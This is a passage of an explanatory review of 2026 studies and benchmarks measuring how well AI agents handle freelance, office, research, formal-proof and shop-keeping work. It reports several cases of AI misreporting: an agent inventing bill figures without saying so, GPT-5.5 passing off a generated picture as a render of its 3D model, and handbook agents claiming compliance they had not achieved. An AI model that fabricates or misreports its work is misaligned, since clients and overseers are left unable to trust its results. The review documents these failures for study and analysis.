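Those costs include failed tasks but not the time someone would spend checking the work. Even so, agents can save money at a high failure rate. Suppose half of the $2.39 attempts fail and a person redoes them at the usual price. The average cost is then $14.79, about 40% less than hiring the person every time. This saving depends on someone identifying the failed attempts.

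People could also use any software they liked, while the agents had the tools their developers gave them. About a quarter of the human workflows involved AI, so the human results don't show what people do unaided. People who used AI for single steps worked 24.3% faster than people without it. Those who handed it the whole task took 17.7% longer, partly because they had to check and debug its work, but they may also have been less expert.

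### Invented data

Some of the agents' failures would have been hard for a client to notice. One agent had to copy figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't extract them, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without saying so. Another had trouble reading the company reports the user supplied and switched to searching the web for other copies.

The agent invented bills because it lacked a workable method and didn't report that it was stuck. These agents did have trouble with images, but this one could read the bills. When Wang and colleagues gave it a description of how a person had done the task, it opened the bills one at a time and got the figures right.

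Manus failed a data-analysis task for a different reason. It couldn't navigate the folders to the files it needed, even with a description of the human method. After a person collected the files, Manus completed the analysis correctly, and 68.7% faster than the person working alone. The problem was with using tools, and better judgement would have helped only if it had led Manus to ask for the files. Both failures are single examples, so they don't show how common each kind was.

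Invented data also casts some doubt on the 83% match. Wang and colleagues found that the reconstructed steps often just repeated the user's instruction. A step labelled as extracting data from receipts could therefore match the step of a person who had read the receipts, even if the agent had made the data up.

People sometimes did useful things nobody had asked for. Two of the three people who designed a landing page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while all four agents made only a laptop version. A client would usually want the other versions, even without thinking to ask for them.

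### Everyday requests in a cluttered workspace

Newer agents do far better on some of this work, but the largest recent study doesn't include people. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 everyday tasks based on more than 10 million real requests to personal assistants. The OpenClaw Foundation, whose own harness is among those tested, produced the benchmark with partners including UC Berkeley. A typical request is 43 words long, but the workspace holds a median of 188 files, such as emails, receipts, calendars and saved web pages. Some files are out of date, and some are phishing emails. Most tasks have a checklist of seven or eight requirements, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them.

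*Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) presented the first results in November, covering 12 models, five harnesses and 53,100 runs. GPT-6 Astra came first at 62.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 (61.9%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (61.4%). A December revision added seven models, bringing the total to 84,600 runs, and the top three stayed the same. One of the new models, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 58.8% but had the best score at the highest effort setting (66.4%).

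Each agent attempted each task three times at each effort setting. GPT-6 Astra passed at least once in 75.1% of these sets of three and passed every time in 48.8%. If every attempt had an independent 62.5% chance of passing, the figures would have been about 95% and 24%. The failures therefore cluster on particular tasks. In about a quarter of the sets, GPT-6 Astra failed all three times, and trying again would probably not have helped. In another quarter, it passed on some attempts and failed on others, though some of that variation may come from the grading.

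### Which requirements did agents miss?

In one ShellBench task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for that evening and write a short note that rules out the restaurants that almost fit and names the exact files it relied on for budget and timing. A saved web page shows one restaurant as open, but an email confirms that a private party has booked it. Another restaurant has a table only at a branch that is too far away. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts passed. Another 518 failed only because the note didn't name all the required files.

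The same attempts score 98% on choosing the restaurant and 26% on the whole checklist. Leaving out a requested file is a failure to follow an instruction, and it is weak evidence of how well the agents judge restaurants. Many users would be happy with a note that named the right place without including every file, though they couldn't easily check the choice without the files.

Agents also missed requirements that depend more on judgement. The table shows five of the ten requirements that agents failed most often, out of 74 safety requirements on 17 of the tasks chosen for public release. The private tasks may contain harder requirements.

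| Task | Requirement | Attempts that failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Write a text note | Cover a child's school pickup, and don't take a work call if nobody can do the pickup | 76.4% |
| Settle freight charges | Don't recommend a duplicate payment or a wrong total | 40.2% |
| Plan a trip to Oxford | Reject a train page saved for an earlier trip, and don't keep a non-refundable seat at the expense of a pickup | 39.1% |
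| Hand over a laptop | Exclude a screenshot that shows a bank upload token | 24.2% |
| Reply to a clinic | Offer no appointment that clashes with work or a family pickup | 19.1% |

An agent can fail the first requirement by not mentioning the pickup. It may have missed the pickup in the files, seen it but not thought it relevant, or taken it into account without saying so.

Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, gives figures that would help separate these explanations. About 51% of the failures involved omitted information, and in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected it. That would mean the agent found what it needed and left it out in about 44% of all failures. The revised paper is more cautious, and in it Koc and colleagues say that their counts for the restaurant task can't show which records an agent read or why it left one out.

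### How much of the failure is strict scoring?

All-or-nothing scoring makes small error rates look large. *HANDBOOK.md* (Chen, 2026) tests agents on office tasks in areas such as insurance and medical billing, which they must carry out while following a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The best of 30 configurations passed 36.2% of trials. Each task has about 13 requirements, so an agent that met each one 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 35% of trials. A manager might use such an agent for drafts but not let it pay invoices unsupervised.

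A program checks those requirements, so no grader's opinion is involved. The failures also suggest that strict scoring isn't the full explanation. Agents let a plausible request override the handbook, or carried out a required check and then acted against its result. They also lost track of detailed rules in long tasks and reported that they had complied when they hadn't. Acting against the result of a check is a clear example of the gap between knowing and doing. Losing track of a rule over a long task could instead come from how the harness manages memory.

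ShellBench's grades are less certain. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the competing models, graded 90 of the 100 tasks, including its own attempts. When people graded a sample of individual requirements without seeing its verdicts, they agreed with 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. It therefore probably passed some attempts and failed others by mistake. Each task has seven or eight requirements, so even a few errors can change many results, and nobody compared the model's grades with people's for whole tasks.

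The scores also depend on what counts as finished work. In *EverydayBench* (2026), agents do 77 everyday tasks on the live web, such as making travel plans and product recommendations, and must produce something a user could rely on. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, both in the Claude Code harness, tied for first with 42 tasks each (54.55%). Across all 23 configurations, 32.3% of runs met the standard. Agents commonly fell short by giving plausible information that was not complete, usable and well supported.

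### How much depends on the harness?

On ShellBench, the model usually mattered much more than the harness. The best and worst of 18 models typically differed by 47.9 percentage points within the same harness, while a single model typically differed by 8.3 points between its best and worst harnesses. Among the five best models, however, the harness mattered slightly more than the model.

| Model | Best harness | Worst harness |
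|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% (Pi) | 55.4% (Claude Code) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65.3% (Hermes) | 60.0% (OpenClaw and Codex) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.7% (Hermes) | 53.2% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 60.6% (Pi and Hermes) | 56.6% (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 63.7% (Codex) | 54.1% (Claude Code) |

That comparison is partly an artefact, because picking the five highest scorers guarantees that their scores are close together. Still, someone choosing among these models could gain or lose more by changing the harness than by changing the model. No harness was best for every model, and the harnesses' average scores across all 18 models were within 2.5 points of each other.

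Some of these gaps have nothing to do with judgement. In Claude Code, 13.1% of Gemini 4 Carbon's attempts failed every requirement, compared with 0.3% in Hermes and none in OpenClaw. For Muse Wonder Full, Meta's strongest model, the figure was 18.9% in Claude Code and at most 0.4% elsewhere. Koc and colleagues treat failing every requirement as a sign that the agent delivered no file. They can't tell whether the agent, the harness or the computers running it were at fault, but a model that almost always delivers something in one harness is probably able to do so in another.

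### Why do agents do worse inside a project?

Most everyday tasks are part of a larger project. Booking a venue is easy to test on its own, but someone organising a wedding does it after settling the date, the budget and the number of guests. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tested agents on 32 everyday projects in which later stages depend on earlier decisions, calculations and files. The projects take place in a simulated world of 70 web applications, and a single project can take thousands of steps. The strongest model completed 31.5% of the subtasks in a minimal harness and 38.5% in a fuller one, but no agent finished a whole project.

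The last result follows almost automatically from the others, though it sounds the most dramatic. If a project had five subtasks and an agent had an independent 38.5% chance of completing each, the agent would finish fewer than one project in 100, so it would most likely finish none of the 32.

In a smaller comparison, Chua gave agents some of the same subtasks on their own, with identical scoring, and they did substantially better than they had inside the projects. If the agents had failed because they lacked the skills or because the scoring was too strict, they should have failed about equally often in both settings, so something about doing a subtask as part of a project made it harder.

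One likely cause is inherited mistakes. An agent that settles on the wrong wedding date in the first stage will book the venue for the wrong day. Another likely cause is lost information. For example, the harness may have dropped the guest list from its summary by the time the agent orders the food. Or the agent may still have the guest list in its context but not think to consult it, which would be a failure of judgement. The comparison can't separate these causes. A further test could give the agent correct results from the earlier stages but leave its long history in place. If the agent still did worse than on the isolated subtask, inherited mistakes couldn't be the whole explanation.

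Saving the work from each stage would help too, since researchers could look for the first mistake. *DeliverBench* (2026) does this for professional projects, such as refinancing a company. Agents submit work at the end of each subtask, and their final package has to be consistent with that earlier work.

This effect also limits what we can learn from the people in Wang and colleagues' study, who did self-contained tasks, as the agents did. A person who has worked on a project for weeks knows why earlier decisions were made and may notice when a new request conflicts with them. But people make mistakes in long projects too, and HandsOffBench's main results compare agents only with other agents.

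### Does the work match a professional's?

Other benchmarks compare a model's finished work with a professional's. In OpenAI's GDPval, as Koc and colleagues describe it, models and professionals from 44 occupations do the same tasks, and experts compare the results without knowing who produced each. But GDPval is hard to use for the newest models. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

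The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI's research arm, Scale Labs, tests agents on real freelance projects. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it has 240 projects worth $144,000 in total. They include architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. Human graders compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief, and the agent succeeds if its work is at least as good.

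The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, or about 38 projects. (The Decoder gives 16.1%.) Part of the rise may come from better harnesses. The newer agents could operate more than 30 professional applications, and a separate critic reviewed their work and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 also had $150 per project, three times the other models' budget, because its tokens cost more.

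The center also built an automated judge and adjusted it to agree with human graders on earlier models, but the judge badly overrated the newer ones.

| Model | Success according to people | Success according to the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

In one of GPT-5.5's projects, for example, the client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made a crude, untextured 3D model and produced an attractive picture separately with an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this, and an AI judge may not be able to use the software well enough to do so. The fake picture is much like the bills that an older language model invented in Wang and colleagues' study. Poor 3D skills explain the crude 3D model, but GPT-5.5 made a separate choice to present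 the generated picture as if it came from that model.

Most of the other shortfalls that the Center for AI Safety describes concern skill and tools. Fable 5 designed an engagement ring that looked good at first glance, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded. Agents still can't do some work that a skilled person finishes quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a game that runs in real time. Yet they can take minutes to complete some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours.

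As a result, agents did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. The Remote Labor Index compares different kinds of work, so a short music job can be harder for an agent than a long programming job. HandsOffBench doesn't contradict this, because Chua compared the same subtasks alone and inside a project.

The professionals and agents had the same brief and input files, but the agents had up to 24 hours, a spending limit and a fixed set of software, while the professionals were doing a real job for a client. The professional's work also counts as correct by definition, so the test has no human score to compare with 15.8%. A second freelancer given the same brief would surely fall short of the first on some projects, so an agent could match people without scoring 100%.

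None of these results cover the latest models. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, it promised "professional outputs that match industry standards" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the six met Epoch's standard for its own employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. This is one employer's standard for its own kind of work, but an agent would have to meet it to take over a job there.

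## Do agents show judgement when nobody has defined success?

Clients tell freelancers what they want, but researchers often have to work out for themselves what would count as a good answer, what evidence would settle the question and when to give up on an idea. Getting one of these decisions wrong doesn't produce an error message.

### Two papers that agents tried to write

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this kind of work with what it calls shadow evaluations. The team gave an agent the central question of an unpublished research paper, then asked researchers who had written the paper to review the result as if it were a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the paper was unpublished, the agent couldn't look up the findings, and the reviewers had already spent months on the same question.

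The first question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its weights, the internal numbers set in training. The second was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data and loses accuracy without warning when new data differ from the old. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off only when accuracy drops.

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 for model calls, a separate computing budget and full web access.

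The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the TabPFN paper scored 1. Twelve of the study's coauthors had estimated the chance of at least a "weak accept" beforehand, and their median was 30%.

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven coauthors had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents had trouble when they had to decide which ideas to keep.

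### Ideas dropped on weak evidence

The personality agent set aside 42 hours for exploration and planned to compare three methods. It tried one, saw some basic positive results and ignored the other two, so its exploration ended after five hours.

The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly using artificially altered data. It had more than 100 hours left but never changed direction again, and it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, agreed from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, but called its general conclusion "a huge leap".

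An invented example shows why this was a poor use of the time. Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of being right, and a small experiment would miss a real effect half the time but never produce a false positive. If the experiment shows no effect, the idea still has about an 18% chance of being right. With four days left and most of the money unspent, a better experiment could easily be worth running.

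The set-up may have encouraged the negative paper, because the agent had to submit something and had no option to report that it had failed. But it had time to start again, and it could have given the problem to a new subagent whose context didn't include the failed attempts.

### Unspent budgets and unused criticism

The personality agent spent just over a third of its budget for model calls, and the TabPFN agent spent about 40%. Both could check their spending and the time at any point. One of them declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents misjudge time because they learned from text written by people, who can't reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

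This resembles the early stopping on graded tasks, but when the TabPFN project was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness, the agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and left almost 100 hours unused. Most of the money went on trying out hypotheses, and only a few hundred dollars remained for writing. All three agents therefore paced themselves badly, though they didn't all spend too little.

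The Opus agents also received plenty of criticism. A subagent that could see only the paper reviewed each draft, and the researchers told the agents to use three outside reviewing tools too. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the subagent never recommended acceptance. It also raised many of the points that human reviewers later made. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, complained that its five main traits "appear hand-picked", and the subagent had already said the same.

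The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool. Part of the difficulty was that the AI reviews listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones. The agents treated them all as about equally important, whereas a person who knows the field can tell which are fatal.

These reviews don't show that an AI can recognise good research, since a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well on two bad papers.

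The agents were honest. They dropped attractive claims that their results contradicted, and the main agents caught all five cases in which a subagent misreported something. But both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have got them rejected unread.

### How much do two cases show?

The sample is small. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they were also coauthors of the study with their own answers to the same questions. In a side remark, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which suggests some comparison with the approach Africa's own team had taken. But the main criticisms, that the traits were hand-picked and the general conclusion was unsupported, don't depend on that comparison.

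*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four earlier attempts to write a paper with AI agents. Three failed while the agents were carrying out or evaluating the experiments. The fourth led to a paper accepted at a venue that required AI systems as first authors. Recurring faults included falling back on familiar defaults and drifting from the planned method when it became hard to carry out.

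Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for arguing that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely soon. They recruited coauthors with other views and released reviews and logs, though they withheld some material about the paper that is still unpublished. The coauthors still disagree about the diagnosis. Some blame a lack of creativity or judgement, and others blame "epistemic lock-in", meaning that the agents settled on a conclusion and couldn't take in evidence against it. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the study, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say they want people who disagree with them on the core team next time.

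It is also unclear how much the harness contributed to the failure. A fault in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the personality run, and the agent lost some context each time. The twelve coauthors were asked in advance whether a better harness could fix a failure to produce even a moderately good answer. Three said yes, eight said maybe and one said no. A reader of the essay suggested that keeping to a budget and deciding when work is good enough may depend more on the harness than on the model.

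The Codex run is the best evidence that the harness did not cause the mistakes, since a different model made most of the same ones in its own developer's harness. But the run covered only one of the two questions. The model did do better in one respect, by finding real data in which the distribution had shifted.

The study also didn't give a capable human researcher the same six days for comparison. The original authors worked for months and used far more computing power. Many researchers would presumably fail to write an acceptable NeurIPS paper in six days, though few would stop after a rejection if most of the money was still unspent. Neither model was among the strongest by December 2026.

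### Long projects with a proof checker

Agents have completed longer and technically harder projects when a computer could check each step. In September 2026, Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a program check every line of an argument. Dozens of Claude agents worked largely autonomously for about 11 days and produced roughly 13 million lines, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic reported that Claude agents formalized Fermat’s Last Theorem* (2026). Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that one researcher was in charge of them.

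Someone made the most important decision before the agents started, by choosing a theorem that Andrew Wiles had already proved in the 1990s. The theorem was therefore certain to be true, and the mathematics was in print. The agents still had to fill in an enormous number of steps, but they didn't have to judge whether the theorem was worth proving.

In October, the company Axiom Math finished a larger project, a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills some 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines.

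People made more of the decisions in the project to formalize the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. They followed the first complete proof and gave the agents an initial blueprint, according to the project's website, which credits 31 contributors (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*). The work turned up 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious was a flaw in a published argument for one major theorem, and the project had to work around it.

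That repair went beyond translation, because it led to a new result in group theory. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), reports that the system found the flaw and then proved the new result in collaboration with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification. It is hard to tell from this account how many of the ideas came from the agents.

FormaTheoria, a system developed by a team led from Tsinghua University, paused when it found something doubtful in the literature and passed it to a person, as 韩 (2026) describes in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*. Starting from scattered books and papers, the system proved four major theorems from the same field between January and August 2026. It kept a map of which results depended on which, and recorded failed routes so that agents wouldn't try them again. Its longest run lasted more than nine days.

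Those pauses matter because Lean checks whether a proof is valid, but not whether the statement means what mathematicians intended. An agent that mistranslates a definition can produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Formal proof therefore still needs some judgement, though much less than research in which even the steps are open to dispute.

### What the laboratories measure

OpenAI and Anthropic use agents for much of their own research, and their figures cover far more work than two papers do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, reported that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI was counting running time, so an agent that spent eight hours in a loop would add a full day to the total. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, nevertheless describes the figure as more than three days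 of research output.

The same report contains better evidence about judgement. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI nevertheless believes it has reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

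A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents finished tasks without human help. The table gives the figures reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

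Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Monitoring mostly means noticing when a known measurement goes wrong, so it may require fewer decisions. Code that runs models has to fit a large existing system, although engineers can test whether it works.

These estimates provide little information about open-ended research. In the September report, an AI classifier judged success, and OpenAI included only tasks for which it could find a definite outcome. OpenAI would probably have excluded a question like the one about personality traits. The researchers also chose which tasks to delegate and presumably avoided those they expected agents to fail.

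Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February (Anthropic, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work throughout. The rise is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't show that Claude chooses research directions well, because an agent could lead the building of an evaluation after a person had decided that it was needed.

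### Running a small shop

A shopkeeper has an obvious measure of success, whether the shop makes money, but almost no guidance on what to do next. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat. People from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, did the physical work.

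The shop lost money through decisions that few shopkeepers would make:

- A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. The agent replied that it would keep the request in mind.
- It bought a batch of tungsten cubes, which had become an office joke, and sold them for less than it had paid.
- It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that offered the same drink free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.
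- It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, it agreed and announced an end to discounts, but was offering them again within days.

The agent was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests. Its mistakes with discounts resemble the gap between knowing what to do and doing it. It may also have lost money because it was too eager to please, a trait that is useful in a chatbot.

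Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, ran the shop with better records of customers and costs, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic gives much of the credit to procedures, such as a new requirement that the agent look up prices and delivery times before quoting a customer a price. Because the models and tools changed together, their effects are hard to separate.

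A second agent, which acted as chief executive, helped less and had much the same blind spots as the agent it managed. Discounts fell, but the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents also favoured a contract to buy onions at a fixed price months later, until someone told them that a 1958 law bans trading in onion futures.

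### Checkable success, length or experience?

Project length explains the contrast least well. If length itself were the problem, agents would do worse on longer projects whatever feedback they got. OpenAI's figures do show less success on longer tasks. But the two large mathematical projects took 11 and 24 days, while the research agents made their worst decisions within the first 14 hours, and the shop agent turned down an $85 profit in a single message. Length probably does harm mainly because later work builds on earlier mistakes, and a proof checker prevents many of those mistakes by rejecting an invalid step at once.

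Another explanation is that agents succeed where a machine can check the result. This fits the proofs and the rejected papers. Kapoor and Narayanan favour a similar explanation, and expect fast progress on work with a clear measure of success but not on research as a whole. In its simple form, however, the explanation implies that the shop should have gone well, because anyone can check a bank balance. It also doesn't explain why agents finish only a quarter of the coding tasks in OpenAI's weakest category.

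The kind of check seems to matter more than whether one exists. Lean responds within moments, identifies the step that failed and is very hard to satisfy without a real proof. A monthly loss shows up late and doesn't show which decision caused it. The AI reviews of the research papers came quickly but didn't single out the most important criticism. If this is right, agents should improve when someone breaks a vague aim into checks on individual decisions. The shop's rule about looking up prices is a modest example.

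The third candidate is experience, since agents may do well at work they have practised in training and badly at work they haven't. Kirgis and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 built and released an iPhone app in a similar set-up. No program can fully check whether an app is good, but models have seen a great deal of app code. They also cite a test by Epoch AI in which models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played a complex board game 30 times. The models didn't improve, even though the results were clear and they could keep notes on what they had learned. The game was presumably unfamiliar to them.

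If this explanation is right, training models on open-ended research should reduce the failures in the shadow evaluations, and agents should continue to struggle with unfamiliar tasks even when there is a score. The effect of practice is hard to separate from the effect of checkable success, because reinforcement learning needs a way to score attempts, so models have practised most on work that machines can check.

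Fast, specific feedback explains more of these cases than the other explanations do, but the comparison is also flawed because people had already chosen a worthwhile problem with a known solution for the mathematical projects, while the research agents had to make such choices themselves. One way to separate the effect of feedback from that of choosing the problem would be to give an agent the original paper's hypotheses, data and tests, and see whether it could produce an acceptable paper. Another would be to give agents Lean and ask them to choose new theorems worth proving. Lean would check every proof, but mathematicians would still have to judge whether the theorems were interesting.
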